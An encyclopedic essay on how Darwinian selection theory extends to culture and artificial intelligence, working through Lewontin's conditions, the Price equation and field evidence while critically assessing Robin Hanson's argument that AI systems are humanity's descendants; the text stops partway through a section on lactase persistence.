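# Darwinian selection beyond genes: cultural lineages and the question of AI descendants

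## Selection, lineages and the claim that machines can be descendants

Natural selection is the process by which features that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace discovered it in the nineteenth century as an explanation of how species change, but its basic logic does not depend on DNA. Darwin himself applied it to words, later researchers applied it to tools and customs, and a few writers have extended it to artificial intelligence (AI). These writers hold that future AI systems would literally be humanity's descendants, meaning later things that resemble people because people caused the resemblance. The economist Robin Hanson, the most prominent defender of this view, concludes that people should treat such systems more like their children than like rivals.

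### Variation, heredity and differences in reproduction

In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the theory of natural selection to three principles, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

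Darwin used wolves as one example of natural selection. Some wolves have longer legs than others, and pups take after their parents. Any population, even of slow breeders like elephants, would keep growing if hunger, predators and disease did not hold it back, so in every generation some animals die before they can breed. Long-legged wolves run faster and catch more prey, which makes them a little less likely to starve. They leave more pups, which inherit their long legs, and the process repeats. Darwin thought a great many rounds of this could turn a patch of light-sensitive skin into an eye.

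Biologists use "fitness" to mean the number of descendants a thing leaves over a stated period (some models also count the thing's own survival). Modest differences in fitness matter because they compound over generations. Suppose that one wolf in ten has long legs, that long-legged wolves leave 1.2 pups for every pup a short-legged wolf leaves, and that every pup inherits its parents' leg length, a simplification of real inheritance. The ratio of long-legged to short-legged wolves starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After about 24 generations, nine wolves in ten have long legs.

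A wolf, its pup and the pup's pup form a lineage, a chain in which each member helps cause the next and passes on some of its features. Selection works on lineages, so heredity matters as much as success. If the pups of fast wolves were no faster than other pups, the advantage of speed would not carry over to the next generation.

Lewontin's principles are a good first guide, but philosophers have found cases that they handle badly. If two variants leave the same average number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the population will still change. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out a subtler problem, which is that reproductive success and resemblance have to occur together in the same parents. Long-legged wolves might have more pups on average, and their pups might on average be long-legged, but the population could still stay as it was if the wolves with the big litters were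 the ones whose pups did not take after them.

### Heredity through learning

Darwin's argument did not depend on genes, which he knew nothing about. Offspring can come to resemble their parents by learning from them, and when they do, selection acts on learned skills just as it does on physical traits such as legs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), the same explanation applies wherever things in one generation give rise to similar things in the next. Philosophers call the theory "substrate-neutral" because it applies regardless of what material carries the resemblance.

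Culture is the main alternative carrier among humans. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two of the founders of the modern field, define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning. Researchers call cultural transmission vertical when children learn from their parents and horizontal when people learn from their peers. Culture spreads both ways, while genes in animals like us pass almost entirely vertically, and this difference changes what selection can do.

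An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* works through a standard example, family size in Italy. In the nineteenth century the average number of children per Italian woman fell from about five to about two. It is very hard to see this as selection for biological fitness, since the women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. Learning from mothers alone wouldn't explain it either. Suppose that half the women in a town want two children, half want five, and every daughter copies her mother. The two-child women have fewer daughters to copy them, so their share falls to 29% in the next generation, then to 14% and 6% in the two after that, and the habit dies out.

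The preference for small families spread even though women who held it had fewer children. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman argued in 1981 that women picked it up from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. This process had all the ingredients of selection. Women differed in the family size they wanted, learners came to resemble the people they learned from, and more learners adopted the small-family preference than its rival. So the preference had high cultural fitness even though a woman with two children had low biological fitness. In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model, the small-family habit could overcome this disadvantage only if women were willing to adopt it when few of the women they knew practised it. It could not have done so if they had simply adopted whatever was most common around them.

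### How the theory left biology

Darwin himself extended natural selection to culture in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He quoted with approval the linguist Max Müller's remark that words and grammatical forms are in a constant struggle for life, in which the shorter and easier forms keep winning. Darwin added that the survival of favoured words *is* natural selection, and he meant this literally. He noted that words can retain useless parts, as organisms do, such as the "m" in "am", which once meant "I" and is therefore redundant in "I am". He also imagined a clever member of a tribe inventing a better snare. The others copy it out of self-interest, the tribe grows and supplants its neighbours, and its larger numbers make it more likely to produce another inventor.

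The psychologist Donald Campbell turned such remarks into a research programme in an essay of 1965. Campbell's slogan, for biological and social evolution alike, was "blind variation and systematic selective retention". Variants arise without anyone knowing in advance which will work, and some regular process keeps the ones that do. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, credit the essay with four theses that shaped their own work:

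- Researchers should study culture with Darwinian methods, while remembering that it passes on what people have learned during their lives, as genes do not.
- Culture and genes affect each other. People choose among the customs on offer, partly by inborn feelings of pleasure and pain, and customs in turn favour some genes. Genes that let adults digest milk sugar are common in societies with a long history of dairying.
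- Natural selection remains the master force, because it shaped the preferences by which people choose. Campbell called these preferences "vicarious selectors", since they tend to favour what selection would have favoured anyway.
- Selection also acts on culture directly. If drinking and driving is a learned habit, fatal crashes remove drunk drivers from the pool of people whom others might imitate, just as they remove the drivers' genes.

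The last thesis allows genetic and cultural selection to favour different habits. People with no children can still have imitators, so cultural selection may favour habits that bring people more influence but fewer children.

The zoologist Richard Dawkins gave the subject its most famous terms. He centred the theory on the replicator, which he defined as anything in the universe that is copied. Genes are the standard example, and he called the organisms that carry them "vehicles". Dawkins was especially interested in replicators that can have indefinitely many descendants, such as the genes in eggs and sperm; the copies of a gene in a liver cell end when the body dies. In 1976 he proposed that culture also has replicators, which he named memes, and his examples included tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. The philosopher David Hull offered a similar pair of terms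 in 1988. His replicator passes on its structure largely intact, and his "interactor" copes with the environment, as a wolf does while its genes are copied. Hull allowed that one thing may be both a replicator and an interactor.

*Universal Darwinism and Human History* traces the phrase "Universal Darwinism" to a 1983 essay by Dawkins. He claimed there that life on other planets would also evolve by Darwinian principles, though its replicators might not be genes. He wrote elsewhere that whenever a new kind of replicator becomes possible, it will tend to take over and start its own evolution. Others have since extended the idea much further, including the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed that universes reproduce through black holes and pass on slightly altered physical constants.

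Memes were more popular with the public than with scientists. One common objection is that people seldom copy ideas closely enough. For example, someone who tastes a good sponge cake and then bakes one is probably using a recipe they already knew. A different approach took hold among researchers. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman began it in the 1970s, and Boyd and Richerson developed it in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), using methods from population biology. Modellers in this tradition assume a rule for how individuals learn, such as copying the successful or copying the majority, and work out what happens to a population that follows it, which they can do without memes. A model by Joseph Henrich and Boyd suggests that even if individuals copy poorly, a strong enough tendency to follow the majority can keep a custom stable across generations, because it corrects many of the errors.

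Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, defines the field by the idea that cultural change is an evolutionary process, and Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, finds a pattern in culture that resembles Darwin's descent with modification. The sceptics include Lewontin, who set out the three principles. He and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued in 1999 that culture has nothing properly comparable to reproduction or natural selection, and that forcing it into the Darwinian scheme leaves out social power and the particulars of history.

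The best-known early application to machines came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that intelligent machines would be the offspring of human minds, much as ordinary children are the offspring of human bodies. Culture had long been gaining importance alongside genes, and Moravec expected machines to let it do without genes altogether. He compared humanity to ageing parents who fade away while their grown children make their own lives, and he welcomed this future.

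### Hanson's argument in five steps

Hanson's version is shorter than Moravec's and relies more on the general theory of selection. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he answers critics who say that AI systems can be descendants only metaphorically, since they have no DNA and do not belong to the human species. He replies that "descendant" is a technical term in the theory of selection, of which evolution by DNA is a special case. His argument has five steps.

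1. **Whatever causes similar later things has descendants.** A novelist whose book leads other people to write similar novels has descendants in this sense, and they include both the new authors and the new books. (The exact definition has some complications, which the next section takes up.)
2. **Human evolution now runs mainly through culture.** Hanson thinks this has been true for many hundreds of thousands of years.
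3. **AI systems inherit that culture.** He believes they are already taking in nearly everything in human culture that they are able to take in, and that this ability will grow. He expects them to share human behaviour and often to have similar bodies.
4. **Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants.** They do this even when the descendants are different from them, Hanson says, and they are wary of rivals who live alongside them even when the rivals are similar. He places future AI systems among the descendants, since they do not yet exist and so cannot be anyone's present rivals.
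5. **People should therefore indulge AI successors.** A successor here is whatever kind of agent comes to shape the future after present-day humans. Hanson does not think all descendants have an equal claim. The ones most worth indulging inherit more features, need more support, do less harm to other descendants, and are likelier to spread widely across a broad range of possible futures. He expects advanced AI systems to do well by this standard.

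Step 1 is a definition, so no experiment could refute it, but one can ask whether it matches how selection theorists use the word and whether it identifies anything useful. Hanson adds the factual claim that selection of this kind happens wherever it is possible.

The next three steps are empirical. Testing step 2 requires a way to measure the influence of both processes it compares. Testing step 3 means finding out what AI systems take from people, but the step also depends a little on definition, because Richerson and Boyd's account of culture refers to learning from members of one's own species, which an AI system trained on human writing does not do. Step 4 is a generalisation about how animals and people behave, and the argument holds only if "descendants" means the same thing there as in step 1.

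Step 5 is a value judgement. Facts about what evolved creatures tend to do cannot alone establish what people ought to do, so someone could accept the first four steps but not the fifth without contradicting themselves.

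## How selection theory defines a descendant without DNA

Hanson first borrows "descendant" as a technical term from selection theory. Theorists had dropped DNA from their definitions long before he wrote, but they still disagree about what makes one thing the parent of another.

### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave an early version of his three principles, in which heredity means that parents who contribute a lot to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too. He pointed out that a population would evolve whether this correlation came from genes, other material in the cell or culture. A population can also evolve without individuals competing for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

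Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he looked for examples smaller than organisms. In experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, strands of RNA multiplied in a mixture of an enzyme and the building blocks of RNA, and copying mistakes produced mutants. When the researchers added a chemical that interfered with copying, the original strand doubled in 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant in 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage. Lewontin also discussed Oparin's theory of the origin of life, in which droplets of mixed chemicals grew, divided and broke up at rates that depended on their composition. Compositions that grew fast and held together would replace the others, even if no molecule in the droplets served as a template for another.

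Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed a flaw in the 1970 wording with a simple case. If tall people have more children than short people and height runs in families, the population becomes taller. This happens even if height makes no difference to how many children people have in the next generation, so that children do not inherit their parents' fitness. The trait therefore has to be heritable, rather than fitness, as Lewontin wrote in later versions. Godfrey-Smith adds that because heredity requires only comparative resemblance, selection does not require Dawkins's faithfully copied replicators.

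In 1985 Lewontin called his three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient", a line quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Philosophers have challenged both claims.

### The Price equation

With Lewontin's conditions one can judge whether a population should change, but not how much of the change is due to selection. For that, theorists use an equation that George Price introduced in the early 1970s:

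Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- z is a number that measures some trait of an individual, such as height. Its average among the parents is z̄, and Δz̄ is the average among their descendants minus z̄.
- w is an individual's relative fitness, meaning the number of descendants it leaves divided by the average number for its generation.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. To calculate it, average w × z over all the parents and subtract z̄. (This shortcut works because w always averages 1.) The result is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants.
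- Δz, without the bar, belongs to a single parent. It is the average trait of that parent's descendants minus the parent's own trait.
- E(w × Δz) is the average of w × Δz over all the parents. Parents with many descendants count for more in it, and parents with none count for nothing.

The first term is usually called selection and the second transmission. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives them in two steps. The first step lists each parent's trait once for every descendant it leaves. The average of this list differs from z̄ by the selection term. The second step replaces each entry with the descendant's actual trait, which shifts the average by the transmission term. The derivation requires only that every member of the later group has a parent in the earlier one, so the equation is true whatever caused the change.

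A case devised by the philosopher Robert Brandon, and discussed by Godfrey-Smith, shows that Lewontin's three conditions are not sufficient for change. Twelve people have three levels of wealth. Richer people have more children, and richer parents tend to have richer children, so all three conditions hold. But some children end up one level poorer than their parents, and the next generation has the same spread of wealth as the last. With Brandon's numbers, selection raises average wealth by 0.11 and transmission lowers it by 0.11, so the two terms cancel.

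### Ten people and two practices

To use the equation, an analyst must first know who descends from whom. Birth determines this for wolves, but for learned practices the analyst has to choose a rule.

In a group of ten people, four hold practice A, which scores 1, and six hold practice B, which scores 0, so the average is 0.4. Over the next year nobody is born or dies, but two of the B-holders adopt A, which raises the average to 0.6. How much of the rise was selection?

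Suppose each person's parent is whoever they took their practice from. People who kept their practice took it from their own earlier selves, and each convert took A from an A-holder. The four A-holders then have six descendants (their own later selves and the two converts), an average of 1.5 each. The six B-holders have four, an average of 0.67 each. The average for the whole group is 1, so these figures are also relative fitnesses. Averaging w × z over the ten people gives (4 × 1.5) / 10 = 0.6, and subtracting 0.4 leaves a covariance of 0.2. Every descendant has the same practice as its parent, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise.

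If each person's parent is instead their own earlier self, everyone has exactly one descendant, so fitness is equal and the covariance is zero. The two converts count as B-holders whose descendants hold A, so Δz is 1 for two people out of ten and the transmission term is 0.2. Under this rule, the same rise involved no selection.

Now suppose one of the converts gives up B and tries to copy an A-holder, but ends up with a muddle that scores 0, so the average only reaches 0.5. If the A-holder still counts as the parent, the A-holders keep their six descendants and selection still contributes 0.2. One descendant in ten now scores 1 less than their parent, so transmission subtracts 0.1. If earlier selves are the parents, selection contributes nothing and the one successful convert contributes 0.1 through transmission. But the failed convert may have slipped back into B, in which case an analyst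 could say that they took nothing from the A-holder and descend from their earlier self. The A-holders then have five descendants, and selection accounts for the whole 0.1 increase.

| Outcome | Parent of a convert | Descendants per A-holder | Descendants per B-holder | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both learn A | The A-holder they copied | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both learn A | Their earlier self | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
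| One fails | The A-holder they tried to copy | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| One fails | Their earlier self | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One fails | The source of the practice they ended up with | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0 |

The ten people did the same things under every rule. The rules differ only in whom they define as a parent, and that difference alone determines how much of the change counts as selection.

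The economist Ulrich Witt holds that culture changes mainly because novelties diffuse, not because of selection. *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) replies that Witt is only claiming that the second term of the Price equation is larger than the first, which it considers an empirical question. It is an empirical question only once both sides agree on a rule for assigning parents. Until then, they could know every fact about who learned what from whom and still disagree about the size of each term.

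Nelson (2005) observes in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism* that people are not locked into their practices as organisms are into their genes, so a practice can spread through a society whose membership stays the same.

The best rule for assigning parents depends on the question. To explain why A spread, it makes sense to treat the A-holders as parents, because they caused the converts to hold A. To trace what became of the people, the obvious choice of parent is each convert's earlier self, since a convert keeps the same face, memories and most other habits. One person can therefore have different parents for different traits.

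Even after the parents are settled, there is more than one way to divide up the change. Okasha prefers a version of the equation that correlates fitness with the average trait of an individual's descendants, and leaves fitness out of the transmission term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

Here z′ is the average trait of an individual's descendants, or of those it would have had if it left none. In the earlier example of the convert who ended up with a muddle, if the A-holders are treated as parents and the two converts copied different people, Okasha's version gives 0.15 for selection and −0.05 for transmission, where the original gave 0.2 and −0.1. Godfrey-Smith thinks that neither version is better in principle. They differ because the person who was copied badly also had more descendants than average. This contributes −0.05 to the change and involves both fitness and inheritance. The original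 counts it as transmission, and Okasha's version counts it as selection.

The covariance can also be positive by luck, and the Price equation doesn't show when it is. Perhaps the two converts copied A-holders who happened to live next door, and would have copied B-holders just as readily. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts a trait as evolving by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction.

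### Hanson's three routes to a descendant

In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson defines descendants causally. Selection favours things that tend to "cause similar future things with a similar tendency", and those future things are the descendants. The "similar tendency" matters because a descendant that cannot have descendants ends the line. Hanson compares such cases to mules, the infertile offspring of horses and donkeys.

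Hanson describes three ways to have descendants. A thing can persist, since its later version resembles it and so counts as a descendant. It can change existing things to be more like it. Or it can help create new things that resemble it, which he considers the most important way. In the example of the ten people, the A-holders got four of their six descendants by persisting and two by converting others, and nobody created a new person.

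Taken literally, this definition gives each convert two parents: the A-holder who changed them and their own earlier self, which persisted. Having two parents is not itself a problem, since wolves also have two, but the general definition does not specify how to weight them, and neither does Hanson. If each parent gets half the weight, the A-holders have 1.25 descendants each and the B-holders 0.83, and the rise of 0.2 is half selection and half transmission.

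Hanson tests his definition on some odd cases. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in a similar direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants. He accepts this, but thinks they are not worth much as a way of influencing the future. They share very few features with you, and friction soon stops them. An avalanche lasts longer and a nuclear explosion sets off a longer cascade still, but both burn out. Lineages that can continue indefinitely are much more valuable in his view. (Harris has a mathematical measure of something similar, the "lineage exponent", which tracks the reproductive success of a program's descendants over the long run.)

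A computer virus that spreads exact copies of itself also forms a lineage, and Hanson expects it to end soon. It has a better chance of lasting if its author lets it change the copies. This fits Lewontin's first condition, because selection can't act on identical copies. Novels are more complicated because their descendants include both books and authors. Hanson notes that novels depend on people to reproduce far more than people depend on novels. One could equally well trace the later books to the first book, its author or both, so the problem of assigning parents comes up here too.

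### Is survival enough?

Persistence is the least familiar of Hanson's routes because it involves no reproduction. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) quotes an example from Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the tougher quartz grains survive and wash down to the shore. The remaining grains are more resistant on average than those in the original rock. Van Valen called this natural selection in the nonliving world.

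Bouchard has argued in several works that selection does not need reproduction. *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction* extends this view to communities and ecosystems, which fit poorly into models of populations with parents and offspring. The biologist Ford Doolittle has made a similar case for clades. A clade is an ancestral species and all its descendant species. Clades do not have offspring, but those with many species in many places are harder to wipe out, so they become more common among the survivors. The debate continues in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026), which compares Darwinian selection with persistence in systems that do not replicate.

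Bourrat agrees that survival alone can count as selection, and he used computer simulations to find out what it lacks. He began with 5,000 individuals that could not reproduce, each with a fixed chance of surviving every time step. The hardiest lasted longest, but the population soon died out. He then added one individual that could produce offspring, though its offspring could not reproduce. In a typical run, this delayed extinction until about step 700.

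In the next model, individuals that could reproduce passed the ability on to at most a fifth of their offspring. This was enough for the population to recover from its initial collapse and hold its size. But the hardiest individuals levelled off at around 5% of the population, because each newborn's chance of survival was drawn at random. They took over only when Bourrat let offspring inherit their parents' chances of survival.

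Bourrat also let the inheritance of reproductive ability mutate. After about 104,000 steps, more than 99.5% of the population could reproduce. He concludes that reliable heredity can be a product of selection, so it cannot be a precondition for every kind of selection.

Okasha calls selection among things that survive but don't reproduce "weak" and finds it uninteresting because it cannot produce adaptations. Bourrat thinks it is the same process as ordinary selection, but he largely concedes the point about adaptations. When a good variant multiplies, there are more individuals in which the next improvement might occur. If it only survives, a whole series of improvements must occur in the same individual, which is extremely unlikely without an enormous population.

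Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Underqualified*, distinguish subset selection from successor selection. When a fox kills some of the chickens in a flock, that is subset selection, because the survivors are a subset of the original flock. Successor selection also involves replication, so the later group contains new individuals. They count both as selection but reserve "Darwinian evolution" for repeated rounds of successor selection that keep producing new variation.

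Lewontin's conditions are therefore still necessary for the kind of selection that builds eyes, though perhaps not for every kind. This also limits Hanson's first route. By that route, someone who lives to a great age and influences nobody has a descendant at every later moment of their life, but their lineage ends when they die.

### Must a parent supply material?

A wolf pup begins as cells from its parents' bodies. This physical continuity is central to the philosopher James Griesemer's account of reproduction. He uses the term "progeneration", which Bourrat explains as producing new things that overlap materially with the old ones. If all descent required material overlap, converts to A would not descend from the A-holders, who gave them only an example to follow, and an AI system trained on people's writing would not descend from the writers.

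The requirement has some appeal because one could find a thing's parents by tracing where its parts came from, and analysts would have less freedom to pick whichever parents suited them. But it would rule out some cases within biology. Prions are misfolded proteins that make the normal proteins they touch misfold and become infectious too. As Aldrich and colleagues note, prions are widely regarded as replicators, yet a newly misfolded protein is still made of its original material. This is a molecular example of conversion, Hanson's second route. The requirement also fits poorly with the RNA in Spiegelman's experiments, since the enzyme built the new strands from loose components in the mixture.

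Lewontin's conditions do not mention material, and Godfrey-Smith's 2007 summary requires only inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. Material overlap seems to be a feature of how organisms reproduce, and selection in general can work without it. Hanson's position is well supported here. But anyone who drops the requirement of material overlap needs another way to identify parents, and has to show that the earlier thing caused the later one to resemble it.

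### From marginal to paradigm cases

Godfrey-Smith grades borderline cases. In the 2007 paper, he treats survival alone as a fragment of a process whose clearest examples include reproduction and run over many generations. He sees no point in asking how small a fragment can be and still count as natural selection.

His book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) develops this into a space in which every population has a position. One dimension is how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck or location. A third is how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes slightly. If tiny changes have wildly different effects, selection has trouble improving anything step by step. Populations that do well on all of these, such as Darwin's wolves, are paradigm cases. Marginal populations meet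 the conditions only partly or barely. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that the scheme also extends to populations that are not Darwinian at all.

Hanson's examples are spread widely across this space. The pebbles are at or beyond the margin, because a pebble inherits little more than a direction of movement, and the number of others it hits depends mostly on where they lie. A virus that copies itself perfectly has excellent heredity but no variation. Novels vary a lot, but their heredity is loose because an author borrows from many books at once.

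The position of a learned practice is harder to guess because it depends on how much learners take from the particular person they copied. Learners tend to rebuild a practice in a similar form whatever version they saw. This tendency, called cultural attraction, would push the practice towards the margin, since a resemblance that arises only because everyone's mind works the same way is not heredity in the required sense.

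### Does a definition that covers pebbles explain anything?

One objection is that a definition broad enough to make a pebble someone's descendant explains nothing. Aldrich and colleagues answer a more general form of this objection by pointing out that the laws of motion apply to planets, rockets and billiard balls, and nobody thinks them empty because of it. But the laws of motion also predict where the billiard ball will go. The Price equation holds for any change, so it cannot predict anything until someone adds facts about what causes differences in fitness and how inheritance works.

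Aldrich and colleagues accept that Darwinian principles are not enough on their own, even in biology. For example, natural selection alone does not explain why some birds are dull and others colourful. A fuller explanation adds that dull birds may be hiding from predators and colourful ones may be competing for mates. They see the general theory as a framework that leads researchers to look for the sources of variation, the means of inheritance and the causes of success. They also restrict the theory to "complex population systems", which excludes things like pebbles. The members of such a system need energy and materials to keep going, face local scarcity, and can retain solutions to their problems and pass them on.

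Hodgson and Knudsen similarly want principles general enough to cover both nature and society, but no more general, because they believe that the more a theory covers, the less we learn from it about any particular case. They define replication broadly as one thing causing another that is similar to it, with information passing between them. They then define a narrower class of "generative replicators", which also contain something like a program that turns signals from the environment into instructions for development. Genes qualify, but prions, birds' nests and photocopies do not. They argue that only generative replication allows complexity to grow without limit, a substantial claim that could turn out to be wrong.

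Hodgson and Knudsen use bicycles to illustrate the need for mechanisms. Historians can trace lineages of bicycle design, and the philosopher Matt Gers counts bicycles as things that reproduce. But Hodgson and Knudsen point out that bicycles left together, even oiled and polished, will not produce more bicycles. They say the relevant replicators are the relations among people who share knowledge of how to make and use bicycles.

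These are good defences of Darwinian social science, but they do not rescue Hanson's definition, because both work by excluding cases that he includes.

Nelson welcomes a general theory of variation and selection but objects to the narrower version that expects culture to contain close counterparts of genes and organisms. Engineers consider many designs and discard most of them before building anything, so much of the variation and selection happens in people's heads. A firm can drop a bad practice without going bankrupt. Scientists usually judge a theory by the evidence, and in the long run that judgement affects its supporters' reputations more than their reputations affect the judgement. Nelson thinks the explanation in such cases lies in the standards people use to choose and in whatever enforces those standards, so counting descendants would show which theory won without explaining why.

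Hanson makes one substantive claim about selection, which is that it happens whenever it is possible and that what it favours tends to spread everywhere it can. This is too strong as a universal rule. In Brandon's example, selection favours wealth in every generation, yet the rich never become more common. Harris makes a related point by letting z in the Price equation stand for fitness itself. The selection term then equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall if offspring are exactly like their parents. If offspring can differ from their parents, the transmission term may be negative and average fitness may fall.

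Hanson can reply to the pebble objection that he never claimed all descendants were important. A pebble satisfies the definition but comes near the bottom of his ranking of the descendants most worth indulging. But then showing that AI systems are descendants in the general sense achieves very little. The case for indulging them has to rest on their place in the ranking, which depends on what they inherit and from whom.

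## Historical and field evidence on culture in human evolution

The second step of Hanson's argument is that culture, not DNA, now drives human evolution. He writes in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that most human "genes" have been in culture for at least ten thousand years, roughly since people began to farm. His Overcoming Bias post gives the figure as many hundreds of thousands of years, which goes back before the oldest known fossils of our species. The two dates are compatible because the first is a minimum, but testing them requires different evidence. Most of what survives from half a million years ago is stone, while the last ten thousand years have left pottery, writing and a great deal of ancient DNA.

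"Drives" can also mean several things. Culture might change faster than genes, account for more of the difference between human groups, or prevail when the two favour different behaviour. Evidence for one of these need not support the others. Hat styles, for example, change quickly and differ between countries, but they have little effect on survival or the number of children people have.

### Speed

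The anthropologist Charles Perreault noticed that researchers often assumed culture evolves faster than bodies but had never systematically checked. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, gathered 573 rates of change from archaeology, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, and compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. He expressed both in darwins:

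rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of the trait at the beginning and end of a period, and Δt is the length of the period in millions of years. Using logarithms measures proportional change, so a 10% change counts the same for a finch's beak as for a longhouse.

The artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but these averages are misleading because measured rates fall as the period measured gets longer. For example, a beak that deepens in dry years and shrinks in wet ones can change noticeably every year but hardly at all over a century. Perreault found that artefacts follow the same pattern, so he fitted a statistical model that compares artefacts and animals over equal periods. Over one year, a typical artefact changed by 2.2% and a typical animal trait by 1.4%. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42% and 6%.

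A team led by the biologist Armand Leroi later compared modern products such as pop songs and cars with animal populations, and found that they evolved at similar rates. Perreault objected in Inside Science that those animals have generations of about a year, so the comparison is weak evidence about a species that breeds as slowly as ours. In his own data, culture evolved faster than biology over every period when he measured change per generation and assumed a human generation of 20 years. Leroi expected that computers would have shown very fast evolution if his team had been able to include them.

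Perreault's figures probably understate cultural change over short periods. He used only places where the population seemed to have stayed the same. When a pottery style changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the locals adopted a new style or newcomers replaced them, so he may have excluded some rapid cultural changes. He also measured only the dimensions of objects, which may be a poor guide to how fast laws or marriage customs change.

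A bigger problem for Hanson is that these rates measure how far an average moved, the left-hand side of the Price equation, without dividing that movement into selection and transmission. Arrowheads might shrink because hunters copied those who had smaller ones, or because each hunter separately trimmed his own to suit a new bow. Perreault pooled traits under selection with traits that drifted at random because telling them apart is hard.

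Culture has not always changed quickly. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, describe a period of nearly two million years in which stone tools barely changed. Archaeologists suspect that the toolmakers' inherited mental abilities limited what they could learn and pass on. Chudek and Henrich point to newer evidence that cooking, control of fire and complex toolmaking are older than researchers had thought. This makes it more plausible that culture affected human evolution very early, but the age of these practices cannot establish that culture mattered more than genes.

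### Differences between groups

Population geneticists use a statistic called F_ST to measure how much groups differ. It is the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than among individuals within them. It ranges from 0, where knowing someone's group doesn't help you predict the trait, to 1, where it lets you predict the trait exactly.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, applied the same statistic to culture by comparing neighbouring countries' answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. The average cultural F_ST was 0.08, while the genetic figure was about 0.005. If two countries of equal size are split evenly overall on a yes-or-no question, an F_ST of 0.08 means that 64% say yes in one country and 36% in the other. For a gene variant with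 an overall frequency of 50%, an F_ST of 0.005 means frequencies of about 53.5% and 46.5%.

Neighbouring countries differ about 16 times more in culture than in genes, but 92% of the cultural variation was among people in the same country. Ethnic groups within a country differ even less in their survey answers, with only 1–2% of the variance between them.

Bell and his colleagues were interested in these numbers because of cultural group selection, the theory that groups with useful customs, such as helping strangers in battle, outcompete groups without them. This can only work if groups stay different from one another. Migrants make groups more alike genetically by passing on their genes, but they can adopt local customs, which keeps the groups culturally distinct.

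In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) tested a prediction of this theory among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four peoples who herd animals in dry northern Kenya. These peoples compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid one another's cattle. The researchers asked 759 people about 49 norms and found cultural F_ST values of 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. The values between clans of the same people, and between territorial sections of the Turkana, never exceeded 0.058.

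They then described situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and asked whether helping was right. If competition between cultural groups had shaped these norms, people should favour strangers from culturally similar groups, and they did. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 roughly halved the predicted chance that someone would endorse cooperating. One exception was that the Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, even though they were culturally closer to the clan. The Samburu are stronger, and the Rendille need to stay on good terms with them.

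This is some of the best field evidence for the theory, but it covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show a norm spreading because the group that held it won. Cultural difference was also closely correlated with geographic distance (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding were the least tied to distance and the best predictor of cooperation.

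Theorists also disagree about the mechanism. Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues built models in which cultural transmission makes cooperation harder to evolve. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2010), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, trace the disagreement to an assumption about speed. If people adopt local customs slowly compared with the rate of migration, migration erases the differences between groups that group selection requires. They think real cultures adapt fast enough to stay different, and the F_ST figures support this view, at least for countries and for peoples like those in Kenya.

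### Milk

Dairying is the standard example of genes and culture affecting each other. Young mammals digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase, and most make much less of it after weaning. About a third of human adults keep making it, a trait called lactase persistence. In Europe, the trait comes mainly from a single genetic variant.

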